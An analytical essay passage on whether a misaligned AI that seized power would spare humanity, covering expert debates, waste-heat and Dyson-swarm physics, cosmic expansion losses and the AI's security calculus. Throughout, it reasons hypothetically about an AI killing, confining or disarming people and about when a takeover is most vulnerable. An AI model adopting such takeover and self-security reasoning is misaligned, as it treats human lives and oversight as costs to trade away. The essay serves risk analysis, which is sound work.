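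Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's other preferences to distort a preference for preserving humans. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make changes too. Such a preference could also take many forms. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They guess that AIs won't pick up preferences so freely in the first place, and that a preference of this kind wouldn't last once the AI began to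 reflect and modify itself.

On this view, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence that they are nice, because an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice.

In his exchange with Christiano, Soares said he might pay $5 to give every fish what it wanted, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, which he would value more. He therefore doubted that humans have the undistorted kindness that Christiano attributes to them. He pointed out that an agent can decline to spend even a millionth of its wealth on something if a slightly different use of the money looks better.

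Christiano answered that ordinary kindness doesn't work like this, because someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help tries something else. He could imagine some utilitarians, people who want to produce as much welfare as possible, "helping" others in a way those others found as bad as murder. But most people would ask first, learn that the others did not want to die, and not kill them. He argued that this takes some respect for autonomy, not a perfect theory of what the other party would want after long reflection.

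Soares worried more that creatures would accept help than that they would refuse it. They might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager with a foolish philosophy who gains the power to commit to it for life. Another participant asked why anyone with that worry wouldn't just leave the creatures alone. This seems to me the strongest reply in Earth's case. An AI that wants to leave people alone on a habitable planet has far fewer ways to go wrong than one that wants to make them happy. It would still have to protect the planet from its own industry, which takes some care over what people need.

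Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that even this much would survive reflection. He suspected that special concern for whoever happens to exist would stop making sense to a mind as it understood more, much as most modern people have stopped caring about the gods of the sky and the harvest. On reflection, he might himself give the beings alive today no priority over others who could exist in their place. Christiano replied that this was really a prediction about humans, one that most humans would find hard to believe. Greenblatt also found it implausible.

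Soares said that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them, and that he wasn't sure he would put his confidence in his overall view above 90 percent.

He returned to the subject in 2025, in a short response to Greenblatt's notes on fatalities. He wrote that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably get distorted, and that the people now alive probably wouldn't be what best satisfied them. If they were, he thought, the result would probably be unpleasant. He also doubted that AIs would save copies of people to sell to aliens. He considered that outcome rather specific, and noted that most versions of it include a step most people would call death.

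Part of this disagreement is about words. Greenblatt already counts it as death if an AI rewires people to approve of it, or changes them without their consent in a way they would think as bad as dying. Both men would therefore count humanity as dead if an AI altered people in these ways. They disagree about how likely an AI that cares slightly about people is to respect their refusal to be changed.

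### What the two camps agree on

Nobody in this dispute expects an indifferent AI to leave Earth habitable. Christiano accepts that complete indifference could kill people, but he thinks a war between AIs, a violent takeover by a weak AI, or preferences that conflict with human survival are more likely to do so.

Both camps also think the death toll is the smaller part of the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares write that losing all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if some happy people lived on in what they call a terrarium. They don't object to the heirs being machines. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they do care about other beings' values, and expect AIs to fail those too. Christiano said he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation,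 not only about whether people literally die. He would find the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10 percent or 90 percent. Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths of it shouldn't much change what anyone does now.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if a takeover would not bring near-certain death, writers who predict it are frightening people with something false, like a climate activist who says that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anybody. He suspected that most people would, on reflection, want more than pleasant lives for themselves and those they love. He also saw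 no need to mention every exotic way someone might survive, since people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without bringing it up.

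## How long sparing Earth would delay the AI

Guesses at this delay range from hours to three years. Nearly all are a sentence or two in a comment thread, with no calculation. A better estimate has to start from what the AI would need to avoid doing to spare Earth, and when. At first, the danger is heat from the AI's industry on the ground. Later, most of the industry is in space, and the danger is the shade and waste heat of the Dyson swarm.

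### Heat on the ground

Machines, including computers, turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the heat from computers grows in strict proportion to how much they compute and how fast.

So far, humanity's waste heat has had a tiny effect on the planet as a whole. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put that heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 6,000 times as much. But if waste heat kept doubling, it would match the absorbed sunlight in fewer than 13 doublings.

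A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. From this Balbi and Lingam get a simple formula for the warming Δ*T*:

Δ*T* / *T*₀ = (1 + *Q* / *F*)^(1/4) − 1

Here *T*₀ is Earth's present average temperature of 288 kelvins (15 °C), *Q* is the waste heat per square metre and *F* is the absorbed sunlight. They also collect estimates of how much warming life can tolerate. A rapid rise of 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide. With a rise of 12 °C, heat stress would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With a rise of around 42 °C, the planet would start to lose its water. Putting these rises into the formula gives the following rough figures, which are not in their paper.

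| Warming | Waste heat compared with today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 500 times | 9 |
| 12 °C | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 42 °C | 4,300 times | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1 percent a year would make its planet uninhabitable through waste heat in less than a thousand years. An AI whose industry doubled every month would reach the first row of the table in nine months and the last in a year.

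Solar power on the ground can add less heat, because the panels mostly use energy that Earth would have absorbed anyway. They add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, perfectly black panels that converted all the light they caught into useful power would add 0.3 watts of heating for every watt they supplied. Real panels convert only part of the light, so they need more area and add more heat for each watt supplied. By the same reasoning, black panels with an efficiency of 25 percent would add about 1.2 watts. Solar power also takes up land. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that covering all of Earth's land with panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, about 300 times what humanity uses now, or eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress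 Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth ten times higher. On either figure, an AI that left people their fields and forests would have to stop well short of the limit.

The formula also ignores how long Earth would take to reach its final temperature, and oceans warm slowly. With waste heat at 500 times today's level, the top 70 metres of the sea would take roughly two years to warm by 6 °C. An AI with a very fast-growing industry could therefore exceed the limit for a few weeks and then leave Earth, although the air over land would warm much sooner than the water.

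An AI that didn't care about people could keep building until its own machines overheated. If the formula still held at such extremes, the surface would reach 400 kelvins, about as hot as ordinary computer chips can stand, after 14 doublings, and 1,000 kelvins after 20. Steam from the oceans would trap more heat, so the surface would reach both temperatures sooner. So by keeping Earth livable, the AI gives up between five and eleven doublings of growth on the ground.

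### Taking Mercury apart

Instead, it could do that growing on the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids, which have no biosphere to protect. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth, and lifting one off Mercury takes about a seventh. Neither has an atmosphere to slow the launch. Sunlight is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury as at Earth. Although the Moon is small, by a rough calculation its surface could radiate away the waste heat from about 2,000 times humanity's present power use without getting hotter than 400 kelvins.

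The best-known design for the later stage is Armstrong and Sandberg's, from 2013. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the available energy to throw material into space, and most of the rest is used to process the material or is lost. Half of the material can be made into solar collectors, which beam a third of the sunlight they catch back to Mercury as useful power. The machines use this power to dig faster and build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn each batch of rock into collectors and put them in the right orbit. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

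The paper doesn't give a doubling time, but an average can be calculated from the swarm's growth. A finished swarm has about 40 million billion times the area of the first square kilometre of panels, which takes 55 doublings in 31 years, or an average of one every seven months.

Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for material to be processed and collectors to be put in place, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume takes five years. By their figures, a collector takes under three days to collect as much energy as was used to make and launch it. If processing and placement took 88 days, the length of one Mercury orbit, their other assumptions would give a doubling time of about 24 days and a finished swarm in under four years. They chose five years to be cautious, and an AI with good factories might need far less.

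The more serious criticism also concerns heat, but on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the planet's core during the work. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the surface would overheat too, because towards the end the swarm would beam a large share of the Sun's output to one small planet. If all of the Sun's power went there and turned to heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvins, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at about 4,000. The post concludes that the work would hit this limit after about two decades, and that the rest would take decades to millennia longer than Armstrong and Sandberg thought. Its method gives about 50 more years if the surface is held at 4,000 kelvins, and about 850 at 2,000 kelvins.

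The post also suggests ways around the problem, the most promising of which is to make the collectors thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would be as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, though they expect the mirror itself to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. If one percent of Mercury were enough for the whole swarm, lifting the material would take about 60 times less energy, and the 850 years would become 14. The AI could also mine asteroids, which are spread out and can cool more easily. But the entire asteroid belt has less than one percent of Mercury's mass, so this too would work only with thin collectors.

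Some published estimates are far slower. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a swarm based around Mars that would take up to fifty years to supply 18 terawatts, only as much power as humanity used in 2019.

### Keeping the Sun in the sky

A swarm that grows by doubling blocks little sunlight until near the end of its construction. With Armstrong and Sandberg's average doubling time of seven months, it would block less than 1 percent of the Sun's light four years before completion, about 9 percent two years before, and about 30 percent one year before. If the swarm doubled every three days, it would go from blocking 1 percent of the light to blocking all of it in about three weeks.

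To keep sunlight reaching Earth, the AI would have to leave a gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth's disc covers only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. Over a year, the disc sweeps out a ring about 0.005 degrees wide, which covers about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sky. An AI that kept the whole ring permanently clear would seem to lose almost nothing.

These figures treat the Sun as a point, which makes the gap too small. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth gets light from the Sun's whole face. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to let all of that light through. A gap that moved with Earth would take up about 14 parts in a million of the swarm, and a permanent ring-shaped gap would take up about 0.7 percent. The AI could recover most of the lost light by putting more collectors beyond Earth's orbit to catch what missed the planet.

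The AI would also have to work to keep the gap open. On their *If Anyone Builds It* page about preserving humans, Yudkowsky and Soares note that collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than Earth does, so a hole between them would not stay in line with the planet. Leaving the ring empty wouldn't work either, because anything that orbits the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit. Each collector would have to turn edge-on or steer aside whenever it was about to pass in front of the Sun as seen from Earth. This would take a lot of coordination, but it wouldn't take the AI much time once the collectors were built to do it.

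Infrared from a swarm is also a problem, because however the swarm uses sunlight, most of the energy ends up as heat that it has to radiate away. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a complete swarm at about Earth's distance from the Sun would glow at a few hundred kelvins.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that life on Earth would freeze once a swarm enclosed the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on where the swarm sends its heat. A swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiated evenly in every direction would send Earth about as much energy as the Sun does now, but as infrared. Earth would be dark and its plants would die, but it might not freeze. If the AI opened a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through, Earth would receive both the sunlight and the infrared, and would warm by more than 50 °C according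 to Balbi and Lingam's formula. To spare life on Earth, the AI would have to open the gap and also aim the heat elsewhere.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied swarms of solar cells, which work poorly when hot. He found that only a swarm extending beyond Earth's orbit would keep the cells cool enough while letting life on Earth continue, and that even this would warm the planet. A partial swarm at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. The silicon needed would have about 40 percent of Mercury's mass.

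Four percent of the Sun's output is plenty for an AI that mainly wants to reach other galaxies. The six hours in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is how long the launches would take with a complete swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power. With Peters's partial swarm, they would take about two days. An AI could therefore send out all its probes before it had dimmed or warmed Earth very much, and build the rest of the swarm later with a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Shading is a threat to people if the AI is careless, but avoiding it adds little to the delay. Most of the delay comes earlier, when the AI has to stop growing on Earth.

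### How fast industry could double

The length of that stage depends on how quickly the AI's industry can double in size. The best recent work on this is Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced the human workers with robots and computers, let the economy reinvest everything it made, and calculated how fast it could grow with the production methods of 2017. He found that it could double in about a year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for the time it takes to build things. He regards this as conservative because those methods suit human workers and because technology would improve.

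In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder drops the old methods and designs a power system for rapid copying. Its solar panels are thin plastic films, like the sheets farmers lay over soil. Robots roll them out and staple them to the ground, and they only have to last a year. A version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines produces enough energy to copy itself in about ten days. The doubling time is between ten days and a month once he includes the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in making and moving materials. If very small machines could make everything on the spot, without long power lines, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

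Energy sets these limits. Binder thinks mining and smelting would probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains. His designs are also for Earth. About half the energy used to make a panel goes into plastic, and the Moon has very little carbon for making it. But panels in space don't need protection from rain, and in a suitable orbit they don't need batteries for the night. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

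Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also expects very fast growth eventually, with the amount of physical labour that machines can do doubling in days or weeks. People sometimes support such figures with the fact that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which the research group Epoch AI considers weak evidence about machines. Its *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how clever AIs might become but hardly at all about how long a Dyson sphere or an interstellar probe would take to develop. Epoch AI could name only Binder as having publicly done this kind of engineering study with explicit assumptions about AI. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder's analyses showed that such rapid growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

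### From doublings to a delay

Suppose the AI stops expanding on Earth when the heat nears what people can bear, and continues in space with an industry a thousand times smaller than the one it could have used on the ground. Growing that industry a thousandfold takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the AI falls about ten doubling times behind. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ *R*, where *R* is how many times smaller the industry in space is at the start.

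| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Delay from ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | A little faster than the "several days" Binder can't rule out | 1 month |
| 10 days | Binder's fastest power system | 3 months |
| 1 month | The slow end of Binder's designs | 10 months |
| 7 months | Average in Armstrong and Sandberg's design | 6 years |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy with 2017 methods | 10 years |

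The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, but the delay isn't very sensitive to it. A factor of 30 would halve the delay, and a factor of a million would double it. The doubling time matters much more, and its plausible values differ by a factor of over a hundred.

This calculation probably overstates the delay, because it treats Earth's industry as lost. The AI could keep that industry running at a level people can survive, and use it to send machines into space. An AI that wrecked Earth would also have to move into space eventually, when its machines began to overheat. If industry grew as fast on the Moon as on Earth, an AI that spared Earth would lose very little time by moving early, because its lunar factories would be multiplying while the other AI was still building on Earth. It would lose time mainly if growth were slower in space. For example, if industry doubled every month on Earth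 but every two months in space, ten doublings would take ten months longer in space.

Distance could slow growth in space. The path to Mercury that uses the least fuel takes about three and a half months, enough time for 35 doublings if industry doubles every three days. Rather than wait for Mercury, an AI growing that fast would do most of its early building on the Moon, which is three days away but lacks some materials that are plentiful on Earth.

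If the delay lasts for ten doublings of industry, each published guess implies a doubling time. A delay of a month implies three days, a year implies about five weeks, and three years, Greenblatt's upper figure for sparing Earth, implies nearly four months. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's and Soares's views would imply a delay of hours or days, which would require industry to double within hours, but he found such views implausible. Binder notes that the fastest algae double that fast, but they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

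None of the people guessing gave a doubling time or a starting size for the industry in space. One participant in Christiano's exchange with Soares expected a month because the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids have weaker gravity and no air, so an AI could launch material from them very quickly. That person called the estimate very rough, and Christiano replied only that a month seemed about right. A reader who later returned to the subject in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested a few weeks or months. These people have read one another, so their agreement on something near a month is weaker evidence than several independent estimates would be.

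The delay could be as short as a month, but only if industry doubles about as fast as anyone has seriously suggested. Several months to a year seems a better central guess if Binder's power system is roughly right and the rest of industry can keep pace with it. If the AI had to rely on today's methods, the delay could be ten years, well beyond Greenblatt's upper figure. It would be odd for an AI able to settle other galaxies to be limited to those methods, but nothing in the published work rules it out.

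### Shelters instead of a planet

Greenblatt had already suggested shelters in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. A reader questioned whether the delay would be small, suspecting that it made a very big difference whether the AI could start its swarm at full speed with material from Earth or had to begin on the Moon and go on to Mercury, where some delays would be hard to avoid. Greenblatt answered that the AI could still use Earth, because it would have to pause only while it moved people into shelters, which it could improve later as it grew richer. He thought the pause would probably last less than a month.

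Building the shelters should not take long for an industry hundreds of times larger than today's. Moving people into them is harder. Airlines now carry about 5 billion passengers a year, so a fleet with 20 times their capacity could move all 8 billion people in about a month if they cooperated and lived near airports, though many would do neither. The AI could shorten the pause by gathering people early or by continuing to build in space while it gathered them. It would also have to start moving people before the heat became dangerous. If industry doubled every three days, its waste heat would go from enough to warm Earth by 6 °C to enough to warm it by 42 °C in just over a week, although the oceans would take longer to warm.

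How much time the shelters save therefore depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. If it doubles every few months, sparing Earth could delay the AI by years, far longer than a month spent moving people into shelters. If it doubles every three days, moving to the Moon might delay the AI by no more than a month, and getting everyone into shelters could easily take longer.

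## What a delay costs a patient AI

Sparing Earth could delay the AI's settlement of space by anywhere from a month to ten years. A patient AI would care only about the resources lost during the delay, not the delay itself, and most of that loss comes from the expansion of the universe.

### Why galaxies pass out of reach

Space is stretching between our small group of galaxies and all the others, so the others are moving away, the most distant ones fastest. Ord compares galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. Suppose an ant walks along the band while someone pulls the far end. If the end moves away at a steady speed, the ant eventually reaches every mark, because the stretching carries it forward too. If the band instead doubles in length every minute, each step covers a smaller share of it than the one before. These shares shrink so fast that their total never passes a fixed limit,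 and the ant never reaches the marks beyond it.

In the standard model of cosmology, the universe behaves like the second band. Distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. The farthest distance *r* that a light signal leaving now could ever cover is

*r* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

where *c* is the speed of light, *a*(*t*) is the scale of space compared with today, and the integral runs from now into the infinite future. Because *a*(*t*) ends up growing exponentially, the integral is finite. It comes to the 16.5 billion light years that Ord gives as the radius of the reachable universe.

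Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away already recede faster than light. A fast enough probe could still reach the nearer of these, because the expansion of space also carries the probe away from Earth. The galaxies now passing out of reach have a redshift of about 1.8, according to *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026). At that redshift, the expansion has stretched their light to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Astronomers can see these galaxies as they were billions of years ago, but nothing that leaves Earth from now on will reach them.

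### The loss per year

A signal that leaves a year late reaches one light year less far in every direction. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so cutting a radius of 16.5 billion light years by one light year shrinks the volume by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. His table of longer delays begins at a million years, so the first three rows below apply his yearly rate to the shorter delays that sparing Earth might cause.

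| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 10 years | 1 part in 500 million |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 1 part in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 part in 50 |
| 1 billion years | a fifth |
| 10 billion years | four fifths |
| 150 billion years | all but 3 parts in a billion |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

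A month's delay therefore loses the AI a quarter of a galaxy on average, which it might or might not regard as small. Distant galaxies drop out of reach in whole groups and clusters, so the AI would lose nothing in most months but occasionally lose many galaxies at once.

The respondent in *Quick polls on AGI doom* put the loss from a month's delay at something like one part in a trillion. Ord's figures imply a loss about 17 times larger, with a trillionth lost in less than two days. Greenblatt's estimate was closer. He guessed around a billionth for a delay of up to three years, and Ord's figures give 0.6 billionths for the full three years.

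The respondent's error hardly matters to the argument. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people could wait five years. One that would give up a millionth, which is less than Christiano thinks humans would give up, could wait 5,000 years. Correcting the figure changes the decision about a month's delay only for an AI that would give up between a trillionth and one sixty-billionth of its resources. The length of the delay can matter more. A ten-year delay would lose two billionths, so an AI willing to give up only one billionth would refuse.

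Ord finds that these percentages are nearly the same for any probe speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. Probes at half the speed of light could reach only an eighth as many galaxies as probes at light speed, but a year's delay would also put only an eighth as many out of reach.

The probes' speed matters far more than their launch date. Because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, making the probes faster by one part in 15 billion would make up for a year of waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, at 99 percent of the speed of light, could reach nearly twice as many galaxies as their 80 percent version, so a patient AI would reach more galaxies with the faster probes even if it spent a billion years developing them. It would probably do a lot of research before it launched anything. If research set the launch date, some of the time lost by sparing Earth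 might not delay the launch, although a smaller industry would also mean fewer computers and laboratories for that research.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues against a desperate rush by humanity to settle the cosmos. Whole galaxies are lost each year, but he thinks the relative loss is what matters.

### Burning stars

Stars in distant galaxies keep burning before the AI arrives, so a delay wastes some of their light. Ord estimates that stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight. By a rough calculation, a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, with 100 billion stars averaging half the Sun's mass, would turn 0.1 percent of its stars' mass into light in about 7 billion years at its present brightness. Each year of delay therefore wastes around one part in 7 billion of its light, and an AI that could use only starlight would lose nearly twice as much from a delay as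 the table shows.

An AI capable of settling other galaxies might have better sources of energy than starlight. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, more than fifty times what the stars would release. For an AI that could use this energy, wasted starlight would add only about 1 percent to the loss from expansion.

The AI's loss also depends on what it wants the galaxies for. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can use each galaxy separately, so every galaxy it misses is a full loss. An AI that wants to carry out a single enormous calculation might lose little by missing the most distant galaxies. Computers need less energy to erase information when they are colder, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Distant galaxies would have to send their results back before expansion cut them off, about 150 billion years from now, while space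 was still relatively warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies helping in this way might contribute only about as much as one galaxy that waited 500 billion years before computing. He treats this as an upper limit on the benefit of waiting, since computers may not work at such low temperatures, and some physicists have questioned that benefit.

### Time against matter

An AI that spares Earth also gives up Earth's material, about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. On the same assumptions about stars, losing three galaxies per year of delay means losing roughly 10³⁴ kilograms of stars per second, or more than a billion Earths. A patient AI would therefore lose less material by sparing Earth than by waiting a billionth of a second. Earth is more valuable to it for its position, because the AI's factories are already here and digging up the ground beneath them could save weeks or years.

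A post on an internet forum proposed a bargain on this basis, in which humans might help a newly built AI get started, or at least not resist it, in return for Earth. The author first compared Earth with the starlight of the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Its stars turn about 10²² kilograms of mass into light every second, so they radiate away the mass of the Earth in 600 seconds. If human help let the AI begin its settlement ten minutes earlier, both sides would seem to gain. The author then noted that vastly more mass is lost as stars pass out of reach, so a ten-minute head start would seem to be worth much more to the AI than Earth.

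A reader pointed out that the AI would lose far more by sparing Earth than by sparing a random planet halfway across the universe, because it starts here. If it can't take Earth apart, it has to send a small probe to somewhere like Mars and build up from there, which slows it most during the first few doublings of its industry. By the earlier estimates of delay, humans would have to save the AI a month or more to make up for this, over 4,000 times what the proposal offered.

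In reply, the author listed what would have to be true for the bargain to work. The AI would need to be superb at spaceflight, able to reach the Moon within hours and the Sun within a day. It would also need to be so weak on the ground that people could stop its launches and it would have to lie low without a deal. Human leaders would have to recognise that they were going to lose, start negotiating at once, and organise enough of the economy to bring the first launch forward by days. The author came to think this combination unlikely. The bargain would also require humanity to trust the AI forever, while the AI would need to trust humanity for only ten minutes. After a takeover, the AI would no longer need anyone's help, so people would have nothing left to offer it.

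### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom made the classic argument about such delays in 2003, with humanity as the settlers. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster contains 10 trillion stars. If computers powered by those stars ran simulated human minds, every second of delay would mean the equivalent of about 10²⁹ fewer human lives. Even if the settlers were biological people, with 10 billion living around each star, every second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

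Bostrom argued that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put preventing disaster ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. A disaster that stopped humanity from ever settling space would lose everything. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's table supports an even longer wait, since losing 1 percent of the reachable universe takes about 50 million years.

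Bostrom's reasoning applies to any agent that adds up value across places and doesn't discount the future, whether or not it values human lives. A patient AI that wanted paperclips would also lose little by postponing its vast project and a great deal by never completing it. Bostrom noted an exception for people who care mainly about those alive today. They have a reason to hurry, because today's people will die of old age. An AI that could copy and repair itself would not have that reason.

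A patient AI would lose very little by waiting for the sake of people on Earth, but it also has strong reason to remove any danger they pose. A one-in-5-billion chance of losing everything is as bad for it as a year's delay, and a one-in-a-million chance is as bad as a delay of 5,000 years.

For a patient AI that weighs its resources by their share of the whole, both losses fit into a simple condition. Let *w* be the share of its resources that the AI would give up to keep people alive on a habitable Earth, *t* the delay in years, and *p* the extra chance that people, if left alive, would cost it everything. When *t* and *p* are small, it spares Earth if

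*w* > *t* / 5 billion + *p*

For a delay of one month, the first term is one sixty-billionth, so the danger from people matters more than the delay unless *p* is smaller than that.

### Could people build a rival?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would be a real danger to the AI, because having just built one superintelligence, they could build another that might be able to challenge it. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they built next. He adds that watching everyone would also be hard, because clever people would try to defeat the surveillance.

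Christiano thought the AI could, with little effort, bring the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Under the condition above, a *p* of exactly one in a billion would be worth five years of delay, sixty times the month he thought sparing Earth would take. But he said "much less", and serious trouble need not mean losing everything. If the most people could do was set the AI back by a year, a 10 percent chance of that would be an expected loss of just one part in 50 billion.

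Shulman, who suggested the superintelligent guards, added that they could also run people's homes and services and control the local technology. They would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else. If each person had three guards and each guard used 100 watts, as a human body does, guarding 8 billion people would take 2.4 terawatts, about 12 percent of the power humanity uses now. Setting aside that much would delay an AI that began its expansion with today's power supply by less than a fifth of the time its industry took to double, or under a week if industry doubled every month.

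An AI that had only just taken over might not have guards that efficient. It could instead take away the means of building a rival, since training a powerful AI requires many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are both hard to hide. Soares is probably right that killing everyone would take less effort than watching them. But the effort saved is worth very little to a patient AI, so the case for killing people depends on whatever risk remains after it has disarmed them.

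Most of that risk would be short-lived. Once the AI's probes were on their way to every reachable galaxy, a rival that launched similar probes a year later would always be a year behind. If people then built an AI that captured the whole Milky Way, the first AI would lose one of 20 billion galaxies, which is about as bad for it as a three-month delay. To threaten much more than that, a rival would have to build faster probes or send signals that could take over the ones already travelling. The AI would therefore need extreme security mainly between the takeover and the end of the launches. Unfortunately for people, this is also when it would be weakest and its plans easiest to disrupt.

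Killing everyone would carry risks too. Shulman objected that Soares had left out what humans might be worth for trade or science, and how other powerful beings might respond to their deaths. An AI that later needed people couldn't bring them back unless it had kept very good records. If killing people carried even a one-in-60-billion chance that the AI would lose everything, for example because its makers were testing it, avoiding that chance would be worth a month's delay. In the condition above, *p* is the extra danger from leaving people alive compared with killing them, so it could be negative.

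At this scale, nobody can estimate *p* well enough to say whether an AI with no concern for people would prefer them dead for its own safety. The answer depends less on the exact value of *p* if the AI has even a modest concern for people. An AI with a *w* of one in a million could tolerate a *p* hundreds of times higher than Christiano's one in a billion. The danger from people is a good reason not to expect mercy from an AI with a *w* of one in a trillion, but a much weaker reason if the AI cares as much as Christiano thinks humans would.

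Security would also affect how people lived. An AI could more easily guard people in shelters than people spread across a planet with mines, workshops and hiding places, and stored minds would need almost no guarding. Soares thought it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the Solar System and permanently limited to a low level of technology. Shulman replied that an AI could leave humanity a small share of resources without imposing either restriction, because it would lose little by avoiding them. He may be right about comfort and medicine, but a cautious AI would withhold computers powerful enough to train a rival AI.

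### If dark energy is weakening

Ord's figures depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The standard model treats it as a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. Cosmologists describe other possibilities using the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. This ratio is also written *w*, but it is different from the *w* above. A cosmological constant has a ratio of exactly −1.

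Ord describes what would happen if the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density were not exactly −1. Between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate, and only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable. Above −1/3, a probe could in principle reach any galaxy if it travelled for long enough. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", leaving an ambitious civilisation much less time.

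Since Ord wrote, new data have cast some doubt on whether dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies and uses a regular pattern in their spacing to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025 its researchers combined their map with observations of exploding stars and of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The combined data fit best if dark energy had been weakening. With one set of exploding stars, the disagreement with constant dark energy reached 4.2 sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 40,000 tries.

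The case for changing dark energy has since weakened. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) reports that better measurements of exploding stars have reduced the disagreement with constant dark energy to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma, which would arise by chance roughly one time in a thousand. Physicists normally require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Under a different statistical method, 3.2 sigma corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines two large collections into a sample of 2,884 exploding stars and finds 3.3 sigma, with only weak support from the second method. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), from the South Pole Telescope, reports that two of the three main collections now give less than 3 sigma. A more precise DESI result from July 2026 also moved part of the evidence back towards a constant,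 according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

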